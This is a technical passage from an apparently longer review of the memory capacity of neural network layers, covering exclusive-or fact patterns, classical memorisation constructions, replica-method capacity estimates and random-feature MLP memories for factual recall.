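For ReLU layers, the kink argument works with any number of values, so no ceiling appears. Nichani and colleagues trained ReLU MLPs on fact sets with only 32 values and searched for the largest number of facts that each MLP could retrieve with at least 99% accuracy. That number grew in proportion to md, whereas in their experiments with one-to-one facts, the required md had grown like F log F. They attribute the missing logarithm to the fixed number of values, because each correct value competes with only 31 others regardless of the number of facts. Having few values therefore makes the task easier for a ReLU layer, as expected, since each fact contains fewer bits.

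### When keys are sums

The counts so far assume keys that have nothing to do with one another. In a language model, a key may instead combine a subject with a relation. In one of the transformers that Nichani and colleagues construct, the attention layer adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector and passes the sum to the MLP. Suppose the model has to store these four facts about two people:

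| | Born in | Works in |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Paris | Tokyo |
| Ben | Tokyo | Paris |

This is an exclusive-or pattern: changing either the person or the relation changes the answer, and changing both restores it. Under a matrix, the score of any value for the key s + r is the score for s plus the score for r. Paris's score minus Tokyo's is therefore α(s) + β(r), where α depends only on the person and β only on the relation. The four facts require

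α(Ana) + β(born) > 0
−α(Ana) − β(works) > 0
−α(Ben) − β(born) > 0
α(Ben) + β(works) > 0

Every term on the left appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so adding the four lines gives 0 > 0. No matrix can store these facts, and neither can any number of linear layers in a row. The impossibility proof of Barnfield and colleagues uses the same kind of cancellation, though here it is enough to add the lines with equal weights.

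Longer embeddings don't help, because the keys for (Ana, born) and (Ben, works) add up to the same vector as the keys for (Ana, works) and (Ben, born), whatever d is. Cover's count excludes such cases by assuming that any d of the keys are linearly independent.

Larger tables almost always contain such a pattern. For example, suppose 20 people were each born in Paris or Tokyo and each work in Paris or Tokyo, with all 40 facts chosen at random. A matrix can store the table only if nobody moved from Paris to Tokyo or nobody moved from Tokyo to Paris, which has probability 2(3/4)²⁰ − (1/2)²⁰, or about 0.6%. With 40 unrelated keys in 1,000 dimensions, the matrix could store any assignment.

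The obstacle disappears if no two relations share an answer, as with capitals and presidents. A linear layer can then add scores from the relation, which favor all of that relation's answers, to scores from the subject, which favor the correct one among them. A matrix can store every table of this kind if the subject, relation and value vectors are all linearly independent. Nichani and colleagues assume separate answer sets in their factual recall task, so the task leaves out exclusive-or patterns. These patterns are most likely where several relations share a small pool of answers, such as cities, languages or yes and no.

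One product unit can store the four facts. If the four embeddings are linearly independent, there are vectors a and g such that a·x is 1 for Ana, −1 for Ben and 0 for both relations, and g·x is 1 for "born", −1 for "works" and 0 for both people. The product (a·x)(g·x) is 1 for the two keys that should give Paris and −1 for the two that should give Tokyo. Multiplying it by the Paris vector minus the Tokyo vector gives an output that retrieves the right city for all four keys.

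A single ReLU unit can also do this, but only alongside a linear memory. Let h be a linear function that is −1 for (Ana, born), 1 for (Ben, works) and 0 for the other two keys. Then |h| − ½ has the right sign in all four cases. Since |h| = 2 ReLU(h) − h, one ReLU unit provides the 2 ReLU(h) term, and the linear memory provides −h and the constant −½. The constant can come from any linear function that equals −½ for both Ana and Ben and zero for the relations. Without a linear memory, a ReLU layer needs three hidden units.

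Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP can store all facts about S subjects and R relations if md is at least SR, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem also requires the hidden width to be at least about as large as the number of subject–relation pairs that share an answer. For yes-or-no facts, that would be half of all pairs, so the layer would need far more parameters than facts. This requirement may come only from the proof, because in their experiment with 32 values, where many keys shared each value, capacity still grew in proportion to md.

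*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives an explicit construction for summed keys, with three hidden units for every pair of a subject and an answer. The right answer gets a score of 4 and every other answer at most 1. The construction needs a wide layer to get this margin, using 120 hidden units to store 40 facts for the 20 people and two cities.

### Which comparisons are fair

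Removing the nonlinearity from a wide MLP and counting the facts lost exaggerates the nonlinearity's benefit per parameter. With d = 1,000 and m = 4,000, removing the ReLU leaves 8 million parameters, but they now describe a single matrix with 1 million coefficients. If capacity is proportional to the number of usable coefficients, it falls by a factor of about eight even if a ReLU layer stores no more facts per parameter than a matrix does.

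The choice of fact sets can shift the result even more. Dugan and colleagues define the number of parameters needed to store facts as the smallest number with which a layer can represent every possible fact set, but in their experiments they estimate it from random one-to-one maps. This may matter little for their comparisons, which are between MLPs. But a linear memory at d = 1,000 needs about 22 parameters per fact for random one-to-one maps and 1,000 per fact to represent every possible fact set. Their usual test size, F = d²/4, would be 250,000 facts at d = 1,000, more than five times what any matrix could store at that dimension.

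A comparison meant to isolate the effect of the nonlinearity on facts per parameter should therefore use one-to-one facts with unrelated keys, and MLPs narrow enough to match the matrix in both embeddings and parameter count (500 hidden units for ReLU and 333 for bilinear at d = 1,000). None of these layers has parameters that the ceilings make useless, and their capacities can differ only in the constant or in logarithmic factors.

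For a wider ReLU layer with d = 1,000 and m = 4,000, a reasonable target is the number of one-to-one facts stored by a matrix with the same 8 million parameters (d ≈ 2,830), which is about 316,000 to leading order. Even matching the matrix would be a good result, because the ReLU layer's shorter embeddings put it at a disadvantage.

Tests with two values or summed keys are a fair way to find out which sets of facts a layer can hold. A language model probably needs many facts of both kinds, and a matrix can fail on as few as four of them. But when a matrix stores 2,000 yes-or-no facts and a bilinear layer stores a million, most of the gap comes from parameters that the matrix cannot use, so we should not expect a similar factor for one-to-one facts.

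## Memorising arbitrary labels with about one parameter per example

Mathematicians studied how much a hidden layer can memorise long before anyone asked about facts in language models. In the classical problem, a network with a single output must produce a given label, either a yes or no or a real number, for each of F input vectors. Choosing between two sports for each athlete is one such problem, because only the difference between the two scores matters. A single linear unit can memorise the labels of about 2d athletes. A hidden layer can memorise any number of labels if it is wide enough, and good constructions need only about one parameter per label.

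### One hidden unit per fact

The simplest constructions give every fact its own hidden unit. The kink argument did this for ReLU, and *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) proves that F units are enough to store F facts with any activation function that isn't a polynomial. With a single output, each unit has d input weights and one output weight. If the layer outputs a vector of length d, each unit has 2d weights, so 50,000 facts in 1,000 dimensions take 100 million parameters.

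A recent, related construction is the lookup layer in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, which has three hidden units for each subject-answer pair. One unit takes as input the subject together with every relation that links it to the answer, and outputs the answer. The other two recover a missing relation or a missing subject. Each unit squares its input, so a full match counts four times as much as a half match.

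All the embeddings are orthogonal, which makes the layer easy to analyse but very large. With 100 subjects, 100 answers and 10 relations, the embeddings need at least 210 dimensions. The layer then has 30,000 hidden units and 12.6 million parameters for 1,000 facts, partly because it uses three units for every subject-answer pair, even though most pairs have no relation between them.

### How one unit can serve d points

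A hidden unit has d input weights, which can satisfy d equations, so a layer that uses a whole unit for each label wastes most of its parameters. In 1988, Eric Baum found a construction for yes-or-no labels that avoids this waste. It uses threshold units, which output 1 if w·x is at least some threshold b and 0 otherwise.

Bubeck and colleagues restate the proof. Any d points with the label 1 lie on a hyperplane. If the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them, this hyperplane contains none of the other points. Two threshold units with the same weights and slightly different thresholds can then be set so that one switches on just before the hyperplane and the other just after it. Their difference is 1 in a thin slab around the hyperplane and 0 everywhere else. In a plane, for instance, each slab is a narrow strip along the line through two points,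 and two strips (four units) can pick out any four of eight points.

Each slab covers d points, and we add slabs until they cover every point labelled 1. We can use 1 for the rarer label, so at most F/2 points need covering. That takes about F/(2d) slabs, or F/d units. For 50,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, 25 slabs and 50 units are enough. Each unit has 1,000 input weights, a threshold and an output weight, so there are 50,100 parameters in total, or about one per label.

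Isotropic keys are in general position with probability one, but keys that are sums of a subject and a relation may not be. With 999 subjects in 1,000 dimensions, a hyperplane can contain all their keys for "born in" and one of their keys for "works in". Each subject's two keys differ by the same vector, so this hyperplane also contains the other 998 keys for "works in". It then contains 1,998 points, while general position allows at most 1,000, and Baum's slab can't separate them.

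### The ReLU version

A slab made of threshold units gives all its points the same output, which is no use if the labels are arbitrary real numbers. Bubeck and colleagues solve this with pairs of nearly identical ReLU units. For vectors u and v and a small number δ, they take

[ReLU((u + δv)·x − b) − ReLU(u·x − b)] / δ.

If u·x is below b, both units are off and the result is 0. If u·x is above b, both are on, everything except δv·x cancels, and the result is v·x. As long as δ is small enough that both units switch on for the same points, this is exact. The pair therefore computes a linear function v·x multiplied by an on–off switch that depends on u. (A gated layer gets a similar product from a single hidden unit, which Dugan and colleagues use to fit outputs exactly.)

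Subtracting a second pair with a slightly higher threshold leaves v·x inside a slab and 0 outside it. Each of the d points in the slab gives one linear equation for the d entries of v, and these equations have a solution because the points are in general position. Each group of d points takes four units, so 4F/d units can fit any F real labels. For 50,000 labels at d = 1,000, that is 200 units and about 200,000 parameters.

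With two sports, the same construction stores two million athletes in 8,000 hidden units at d = 1,000. This is twice as many as a bilinear layer of any width can typically store at that dimension.

### The size of the weights

These slabs have to be extremely thin because, for random keys of length one, the nearest of the other F points typically lies about 1/(F√d) from the hyperplane, which is 6 × 10⁻⁷ in the running example. A disturbance of one part in a million could push a key out of its slab. The weights are also very large, because the construction divides by δ, which has to be about as small as that distance.

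Bubeck and colleagues measure this with the total weight, which adds up, over all hidden units, the length of the input weights (including the threshold) times the size of the output weight. They compare three constructions on random data:

| Construction | Hidden units | Fit | Total weight, order of magnitude | At F = 50,000, d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slabs of ReLU units | 4F/d | exact | F²/√d | 79 million |
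| Random switches | (F/d) log(1/ε) | error ε | F√F | 11 million |
| "Harmonic" network | F/(dε) | error ε | √F | 220 |

The table omits constants, and its last two rows also omit some logarithmic factors. The second construction draws u at random and adapts only v to the data. It adds units one pair at a time, and each pair reduces the error left by the earlier ones.

The third construction does not need a small δ. A pair of units approximates a derivative, and with most activation functions a large δ adds higher-order terms that make the approximation inaccurate. Bubeck and colleagues multiply the perturbation v by a complex number of absolute value one and average over all such numbers. This cancels every term except the first-order one, so the perturbation can be large. They do this for a polynomial activation and then build the polynomial from ReLU units.

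The total weight a network needs to fit F random sign labels grows at least in proportion to √F. For any single unit of weight one, the sum of its outputs times the labels is at most about 2√F. A network that fits the labels reasonably well needs a sum of at least F/4, so its total weight must be at least √F/8, or about 28 for 50,000 labels.

The harmonic network is the more relevant result for a memory that has to tolerate noise. It shows that a layer can combine about F/d units with moderate weights if a small error is acceptable. Small errors are acceptable in top-1 retrieval because the right value only has to score highest.

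### Why real labels need at least one parameter each

Fitting arbitrary real-valued labels requires at least as many parameters as labels. With the keys fixed, the layer maps its P parameters to F outputs. A smooth map from a P-dimensional space can't fill a space with more dimensions, just as a smooth curve can't fill a square. So if P is smaller than F, the layer can fit almost none of the possible lists of labels.

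*Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (Madden and Thrampoulidis, 2023) applies this argument to a hidden layer with thresholds, which has m(d + 2) parameters. Its theorem requires a smooth activation function, but the argument also works for ReLU because, for given keys, the layer's outputs follow one of finitely many polynomials in the weights, and none of these can fill the space either.

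They also prove that md ≥ 2F is enough when the number of units is even and the keys lie outside a set of measure zero. The result holds for nearly every activation function in use. For 50,000 labels at d = 1,000, 49 units are too few and 100 are enough.

The factor of two comes from the proof's construction. The proof starts with a network that has half of the units, with weights chosen so that small changes to them can move the F outputs in any direction. One such change moves the outputs a short step towards the desired labels. A weighted difference between the changed network and the original magnifies this step so that the outputs equal the labels. Computing the difference requires two copies of the network, which doubles the width.

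Polynomial activations need an extra condition because they have a limited number of coefficients. For units that square their input, the theorem requires d(d + 1)/2 to be at least F. The same number of coefficients limits a bilinear layer with one output. At d = 1,000, such a layer can fit at most 500,500 arbitrary real labels, or about twice as many random yes-or-no labels.

Adding layers reduces the number of hidden units needed to memorise F labels, but not the number of parameters. Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, shows that networks with at least two hidden layers need about √(2F) units when F is very large, and that about twice as many suffice. At d = 1,000, a single hidden layer needs nearly 100,000 units for 100 million labels, while the lower bound for two hidden layers is about 13,000. Two hidden layers can use fewer units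 because every unit in the first connects to every unit in the second, so the network still has at least 100 million parameters.

The dimension argument fails for yes-or-no labels because there are only finitely many possible lists of labels. Eduardo Sontag showed in 1997 that a network needs at least (F − 1)/2 parameters to realise every labelling of every set of F points in general position. For 50,000 points, that is about 25,000 parameters, half as many as Baum's construction uses. Vardi and colleagues report that a bound of this order holds for threshold, sigmoid and ReLU units.

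Sontag's bound applies to networks that succeed on every such set, including sets in which some points are almost identical. A smaller network must fail on some set, but it may still succeed on all sets whose points are at least some minimum distance apart.

### Fewer parameters with more bits in each

Vardi and colleagues make use of this exception. Their deep ReLU network with about √F parameters works like a program that searches through a list. For 50,000 random keys of length one in 1,000 dimensions, with 50,000 possible labels, it would run as follows:

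1. The first layers project the keys onto a line and stretch it until any two keys are at least 2 apart. The positions can be as large as 1.4 × 10¹², so each takes 41 bits.
2. The construction sorts the keys by position and divides them into about 880 groups of 57. For each group, the network stores two very long integers. One strings together the 57 positions (about 2,340 bits), and the other strings together the 57 labels at 16 bits each (about 910 bits).
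3. Given a key, the network finds the two integers for its group. It then extracts the positions from the first integer one at a time. When a position matches the key, it extracts the corresponding label from the second integer and outputs it.

The extraction uses a triangle-shaped function, which a few ReLU units can compute. Applying it repeatedly reveals a number's binary digits one at a time. This requires many layers, but each needs only 12 units.

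The long integers hold about 2.9 million bits in total. The counting bound for these facts is 780,000 bits, so the network stores about 3.7 times this minimum, mainly because it stores a list of key positions as well as the labels. It has few parameters only because the important ones are hundreds or thousands of bits long.

Vardi and colleagues also prove that, with B bits per weight, about F/B parameters are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, for any B up to about √F. Beyond that, more precision does not help, because a ReLU network with P parameters can realise every yes-or-no labelling of at most about P² points, however precise its weights are.

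A single hidden layer can't save many parameters by using longer weights. Vardi and colleagues cite a known bound that a ReLU network with L layers needs at least about F/(L log F) parameters to realise every labelling of F points, however precise its weights are. Longer weights could therefore reduce the parameter count of a transformer's layers by at most a logarithmic factor.

### The gain per weight from the nonlinearity

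These results do not determine the constant for random yes-or-no labels. A single linear unit can store 2 labels per weight. Statistical physicists have calculated how much adding a nonlinearity raises this number if the number of weights stays the same.

The network is a tree-like committee machine. It divides the d inputs into m separate groups, and each hidden unit receives only its own group. The output is the sign of a sum of the hidden values with fixed weights (for ReLU, half are +1 and half −1). The network has d adjustable weights, as many as a single linear unit with d inputs. If the hidden units are linear, a wide tree-like network has the same capacity as the single unit, so any difference in capacity comes from the nonlinearity.

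The calculations use the replica method, which compares several copies of the network, each with weights drawn at random from all the settings that store the labels. The simplest version assumes that every pair of copies is equally similar, which overestimates the capacity if these settings form clusters. A one-step correction allows for clusters, and a full correction allows for clusters nested within clusters to unlimited depth.

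| Hidden units | Equal similarity | One-step correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Error function | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |
| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Square | 4 | 3.375 | – |

The ReLU estimate has fallen over time. Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina (2019), in *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks*, derived 2.934 and first gave 2.92 for the one-step correction. They lowered the second figure to 2.664 after Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2020), in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*, found a different value. Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2024), in *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, calculated the full correction and obtained 2.6504. By this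 estimate, a ReLU raises the number of labels per weight by about 33%.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan also found a simple formula for the first column. If g is the activation function and z a standard Gaussian input, the capacity is

2 E[g′(z)²] / Var(g(z)).

For ReLU, the slope is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the numerator's average is 1/2. The variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π), and the formula gives 2π/(π − 1) ≈ 2.934. For the square, the numerator's average is 4 and the variance is 2, so the formula gives 4. The ratio is 1 for a linear function and larger for every other function, so at this level of approximation any nonlinearity increases the capacity. Threshold units have an infinitely steep jump, and their capacity grows without limit as the network gets wider, though only as √(log m).

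The square does considerably better than ReLU, but its figure of 3.375 labels per weight doesn't carry over to bilinear layers, because a squaring unit has one set of input weights and a bilinear unit has two. A full correction would probably lower the figure as well.

ReLU units can lose their advantage over linear units when the network has to store its labels with a margin. At a margin of 1, the formula of Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan gives 0.52 labels per weight for linear units and 0.37 for ReLU. This reversal happens because the output of a ReLU varies less than its input. If we multiply the ReLU by a constant so that its output varies as much as a linear unit's, the same formula favours ReLU at every margin.

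None of the corrected values has a rigorous proof. Annesi and colleagues obtained theirs by approximating the infinite hierarchy of clusters with 100 levels, then using an unproved scaling law to extrapolate to the point where no working weights remain. The three estimates for ReLU do converge quickly, and the last correction changes the value by only 0.5%. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the architecture differs from a transformer's, where every hidden unit receives the whole input and the output weights can change.

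### Many outputs and top-1 retrieval

A fact set with two values is a scalar-label problem, so the results above apply directly. When there are many values, we have to decide what the layer should output, and this choice greatly changes how many parameters the layer needs.

If the layer must output every value vector exactly, each fact specifies d numbers instead of one. Madden points out that the number of examples a network can fit exactly is at most its number of parameters divided by its number of outputs. Each fact therefore needs at least d parameters, or 50 million in total for 50,000 facts at d = 1,000. The simplest construction, with one hidden unit per fact, uses 2d parameters per fact, so a better one could save at most a factor of two, compared with the factor of 1,000 that Baum saved on yes-or-no labels.

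Top-1 retrieval is much less demanding than reproducing outputs exactly. A single matrix with about 1.1 million parameters can store 50,000 one-to-one facts if the embeddings have about 1,040 dimensions, even though it can reproduce at most 1,040 arbitrary value vectors exactly. The lower bound for exact outputs is therefore a poor guide to how many facts a layer can retrieve.

Networks that give yes-or-no labels can't generally be combined to do top-1 retrieval by computing each value's number in binary. With 50,000 values, 16 of Baum's networks could compute one digit each, using about 800 hidden units and 800,000 parameters, which is fewer than the matrix needs. But top-1 retrieval compares a vector of length d with the given value embeddings, so the output matrix would have to turn each 16-digit code into a vector that scores highest against the right value. A linear map from 16 digits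 to 1,000 dimensions has 16,000 coefficients, or 256,000 bits at 16 bits each. This is too few to match 50,000 arbitrary codes to 50,000 values, which takes about 708,000 bits.

The codes therefore have to reflect the geometry of the value embeddings. Dugan and colleagues make such codes by compressing the value vectors into shorter ones that a linear map can decode.

The constants from statistical physics don't carry over to one-to-one facts either. Each linear unit in a matrix can store 2 bits per weight on its own, but a matrix storing one-to-one facts has a leading-order capacity of only 0.72 bits per parameter, because each right value has to score higher than every other value and all the scores depend on the same weights. An MLP's outputs also share their hidden units, so ReLU's 33% gain on yes-or-no labels doesn't establish whether a ReLU MLP stores more one-to-one facts per parameter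 than a matrix does.

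## A ReLU memory built from random features

Baum's slabs don't directly apply to top-1 retrieval among many values. For that task, Dugan and colleagues credit Nichani and colleagues with the first explicit MLP whose capacity is provably within logarithmic factors of the counting bound. It works much like the outer-product memory, except that the hidden layer changes how similar two keys appear.

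### Raising overlaps to a power

For a query k, the outer-product matrix returns Σ v′⟨k, k′⟩, summed over all stored facts. Suppose a layer could return Σ v′⟨k, k′⟩ᵖ instead, for some whole number p. If all keys have length one, the right value would keep its weight of 1, while any overlap smaller than 1 would shrink.

In the earlier example with France and Japan, the keys for Japan's capital and Japan's largest city overlap with the key for France by 0.6 and 0.8, and both have the value Tokyo. Under the outer-product rule, Tokyo scores 1.4 on the France query and beats Paris, which scores 1. With p = 2, Tokyo scores 0.36 + 0.64 = 1 and ties with Paris. With p = 3, Tokyo scores 0.73, and the memory retrieves all three facts correctly. Krotov and Hopfield used the same idea in 2016 to increase the capacity of an older kind of associative memory.

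A hidden layer can approximate this sum with random input weights. Let a₁, …, aₘ be the rows of the input matrix A, and b₁, …, bₘ the columns of the output matrix B. The construction has two steps:

1. Draw every entry of A independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, without looking at the facts.
2. Set each output vector to bᵢ = (1/m) Σ v′ hₚ(aᵢ·k′), where hₚ is the Hermite polynomial of degree p.

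The first few Hermite polynomials are h₁(z) = z, h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6. Each hidden unit thus adds up all the value vectors, weighted by a polynomial of its own response to each key. With activation function σ, the output for a query k is

Σ v′ · [(1/m) Σᵢ σ(aᵢ·k) hₚ(aᵢ·k′)].

The expression in brackets is an average over m random units, so for large m it is close to its expected value. For a Gaussian vector a and keys of length one, the expected value of hⱼ(a·k) hₚ(a·k′) is ⟨k, k′⟩ᵖ if j = p and zero otherwise. Any reasonable activation function is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, σ = c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, so only its hₚ term contributes to the expected value. The expression in brackets is therefore approximately cₚ⟨k, k′⟩ᵖ, and the layer returns approximately the desired sum times cₚ. If cₚ is negative, reversing the sign of B corrects the sign of the output.

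For ReLU, c₁ is 0.5, c₂ is about 0.28 and c₄ is about −0.08. c₃ and all later odd coefficients are zero because ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2 and |z| is even. A ReLU layer can therefore produce the powers 1, 2, 4, 6 and so on in this way, but not 3 or 5.

### Matching the power to the width

The first of the memory's two sources of cross-talk is the overlap between keys. The inner product of two isotropic keys is about 1/√d, so its p-th power is about d^(−p/2), and a wrong value's overlap with the stored value contributes another factor of 1/√d. Over F facts, the variance of this cross-talk is about F/d^(p+1), times a constant that depends on p.

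The other source is the finite number of hidden units. An average over m random units differs from its expected value by about 1/√m, even for keys that don't overlap. This adds a variance of about F/(md), again times a constant.

*A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits the interference in the same way for a closely related memory. The part due to the finite number of features shrinks as features are added, while the part due to overlapping keys remains even with infinitely many features. The researchers used this split to predict retrieval quality without fitting any parameters, and the predictions closely matched measurements on synthetic data, ordinary images and medical images.

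Nichani and colleagues choose p close to log m/log d because key overlap stops being the main problem once dᵖ is about as large as m. A lower power leaves overlap noise that extra units cannot remove. Raising p above this value shrinks cₚ, which weakens the signal while the noise from finite width stays the same.

The table gives rough values for the simple ReLU version with 50,000 one-to-one facts, d = 1,000 and m = 30,000. Noise levels are standard deviations relative to a signal of 1. By the same reasoning as for the outer-product matrix, the total noise has to stay below about 1/√(8 log F), or 0.107, for every fact to be recalled correctly.

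| Power | Noise from key overlap | Noise from finite width | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Only the second power works at this width. The first power is better than the second below about 4,300 units, and the fourth becomes better than the second only at around 23 million units.

By this estimate, the smallest sufficient width is about 27,500 units, or 55 million parameters (1,100 per fact). That is more than half as many parameters as one hidden unit per fact would require, and about 50 times as many as a single matrix with slightly longer embeddings would need. The constant factor is therefore poor, although the growth rate may be nearly optimal.

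### Why the proof uses the neural tangent kernel

The estimate of F/(md) assumes that each fact has its own value. If C keys share a value, their value vectors are identical, and they contribute a variance of about C/m, without the factor of 1/d. With 50,000 facts spread over 32 values, C is about 1,560 and F/d is 50, so the layer would have to be about 30 times as wide for the same variance.

Nichani and colleagues replace the random features in the full proof and cite only "technical reasons" for the change. Comparing the variances suggests that the main reason is repeated values, since the replacement removes the C/m term.

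The replacement is the neural tangent kernel. When a network's weights change slightly, its output changes approximately linearly, at rates given by the output's gradient at the starting weights. Treating these gradients as fixed features turns the network into a model that is linear in the weight changes. The tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their gradients.

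Suppose the input weights change from A to A + Q, with small Q. To first order, the output changes by

B(σ′(Ax) ⊙ Qx),

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. The proof draws both A and B at random and stores the facts in Q, whose rows are

qᵢ = (1/m) Σ hₚ₋₁(aᵢ·k′) ⟨bᵢ, v′⟩ k′.

For a query k, each stored fact then contributes the average over i of

bᵢ⟨bᵢ, v′⟩ · σ′(aᵢ·k) hₚ₋₁(aᵢ·k′) · ⟨k, k′⟩.

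Averaging the first factor over the random vectors bᵢ gives v′. The second factor averages to a constant times ⟨k, k′⟩ᵖ⁻¹, and multiplying by the last factor raises the power to p. The layer therefore approximates the same sum as before. But the last factor doesn't depend on the random weights, and its typical size is 1/√d even when two facts share a value, so the finite-width noise is of order F/(md) for any fact set, however often its values repeat.

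This expression is a gated layer with gate σ′(Ax). To get an ordinary MLP, the proof makes Q very small and B correspondingly large, so that the first-order change dominates the later terms. This also makes the starting output larger, and the proof leaves out the step needed to cancel it. A second copy of the hidden units, with the original input weights and opposite output weights, is enough to cancel it, much like the ReLU pairs of Bubeck and colleagues.

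The ordinary version relies on small differences between large numbers, which makes it very sensitive to its input. Dugan and colleagues therefore found it impractical inside a transformer and tested the gated version instead.

The tangent-kernel form also makes the memory easy to train in principle. With A and B fixed, the output is linear in Q, so the cross-entropy loss is convex, as it is for a single matrix. Nichani and colleagues contrast this with networks that memorise F labels using about √F very precise parameters and are not learnable at low precision.

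### The guarantee and the matching lower bound

The formal theorem fixes a number ε between 0 and 1 and assumes that d is at least F^ε. The embeddings are isotropic, and the activation function is a polynomial whose degree grows like 1/ε, with no Hermite coefficient equal to zero. If F is large enough, weights that store the whole fact set then exist with high probability as long as

md ≥ F × (a power of log F),

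up to constants. (If M is larger than F, the logarithm also depends on M.)

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial. The proof also uses an odd power p, so that overlaps between keys are equally likely to be positive and negative and cancel on average, but ReLU has no odd powers above the first. An even power might work with a different argument, since those overlaps are small, but they would no longer cancel when many keys share a value. The evidence for ReLU comes from trained networks, whose capacity grows in proportion to md, up to a logarithmic factor.

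The linear theorem of Nichani and colleagues has the same form, with d² in place of md, so both capacities scale with the parameter count. The hidden layer lets the memory grow without longer embeddings and allows keys to share values.

The counting bound implies that no memory can do much better. Nichani and colleagues extend this bound to facts that occur with unequal frequency. If the x-th most common fact occurs with frequency proportional to x^(−α), with α above 1, a model with B bits has an average loss of at least order B^(1−α). For α = 2, doubling the number of bits can at best roughly halve the loss. The MLP memory achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors, by storing the most common facts and ignoring the rest.

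The outer-product matrix works with low-precision weights because its margins are large. Nichani and colleagues start with a matrix whose margins are all at least 1/2 and round each weight to a multiple of 1/(8d). Even in the worst case, the rounding errors leave every margin at 1/4 or more. Since no weight exceeds F in size, log₂(16Fd) bits per weight are enough, which is about 32 bits for 50,000 facts in 5,000 dimensions.

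They don't give a corresponding proof for the MLP. The gated version doesn't obviously need high precision, but the ordinary one needs extra bits to preserve the small differences between its paired units.

### The transformer version

A transformer can also store facts in its attention layer, which moves information between words. Nichani and colleagues study prompts in which a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant words, and the model has to output the answer. There are S subjects and R relations. Each relation has at most D possible answers, and no two relations share an answer.

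The first of their two constructions uses attention alone. One attention head finds the subject and outputs the sum of all answers associated with it, and another does the same for the relation. For "France" and "capital", the first sum contains Paris and the French president, while the second contains every capital. Only Paris appears in both, so it scores about 2 and everything else scores at most about 1.

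This requires d to be at least about max(R, D), and the combined size of all heads to be at least about S + R. If R is at least D, the number of attention parameters is proportional to the number of facts, again up to logarithmic factors. Otherwise the construction can be wasteful. For example, storing the capitals and presidents of 200 countries takes about 160,000 parameters for 400 facts, even without those factors.

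The second construction uses attention only to find the two relevant words and stores the facts in the MLP. The attention layer places the subject vector in one half of the dimensions and the relation vector in the other half, and the MLP receives their sum as its key.

A plain power of the overlap does not work well for such keys, because two keys can share half of their content. The keys for "France, capital" and "France, president" overlap about half as much as a full match, however large d is. Nichani and colleagues therefore choose output weights that produce the product ⟨s, s′⟩ᵖ⟨r, r′⟩^q, where s and r are the subject and relation parts of one key, and s′ and r′ are those of the other. If either part differs, one of the factors is small. This part of the proof doesn't rely on the relations having separate answers, so the MLP can also store exclusive-or patterns.

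Besides the condition on md, the theorem requires m to be at least about the largest number of subject–relation pairs that share an answer. This requirement comes from the same C/m noise as before. The proof uses random features rather than the tangent kernel, whose extra factor ⟨k, k′⟩ would help little when keys share a subject or a relation. On average, an answer belongs to about S/D pairs, so the condition matters most when a relation has few possible answers.

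Experiments support the claim that either the attention layer or the MLP can hold the facts. On a task with 32 subjects, 32 relations and eight answers per relation, Nichani and colleagues could replace MLP parameters with attention parameters and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as the attention layer stayed large enough to find the relevant words.

### Where the construction breaks down

Dugan and colleagues calculate that the theorem requires at least about F log¹² F parameters, while the counting bound is F log F. The two differ by a factor of log¹¹ F, which is about 240 billion at F = 50,000. Using one hidden unit per fact would need far fewer parameters. If d grows with F as in the running example, the theorem's bound falls below the parameter count of that simpler construction only beyond about 10³⁶ facts.

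The exponent in their count should be at least 24 rather than 12, because the proof uses a Hermite polynomial of degree at least 4, so the activation function needs a degree of at least 5.

Most of this excess probably comes from the proof technique. The same technique gave the linear theorem its fourth power of the logarithm, and the exponent is larger here because the polynomial has a higher degree. The rough calculation above suggests a single logarithm for the ReLU version, as for the single matrix, though with a large constant.

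The need for isotropic embeddings is a more practical weakness. Raising overlaps to a power separates the keys but not the values. Dugan and colleagues stretched the value embeddings in some directions and found that, beyond a moderate amount of stretching, none of the widths they tried let the construction store every fact. Replacing each value vector in the formula with the output that best separates it from the other values made the memory two to four times as efficient, but the construction still failed on strongly stretched embeddings. It worked on them only after a linear transformation undid the stretching.

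The construction also fails when too many facts share a fixed number of dimensions. Dugan and colleagues set the number of facts to F = αd² for d = 32, 64 and 128 and increased α. At each d, the number of parameters the construction needed eventually rose sharply.

Overlap between keys is a likely cause. At d = 32 and p = 2, the rough calculation gives a limit of about 250 facts, however many hidden units the layer has. A higher power raises the limit but weakens the signal, so the layer has to be much wider. The theorem has the same problem, because increasing F at fixed d lowers ε, which raises both the required degree and the exponent of the logarithm.

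MLPs trained by gradient descent on the same embeddings showed no such divergence. The limit therefore comes from the weight formula, which adds up the facts without correcting for their interference, not from the layer itself.

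## A gated layer whose weights are solved for

An obvious way to correct for interference between facts is to solve for weights that give the right outputs. This is hard in an ordinary MLP because the unknown input weights are inside the nonlinearity. A gated layer has two input matrices, and only the gate matrix G is inside the nonlinearity. Dugan and colleagues fix G at random values, so the output is linear in the other input matrix, A, and they can solve for A with linear algebra alone.

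### Storing one number per key

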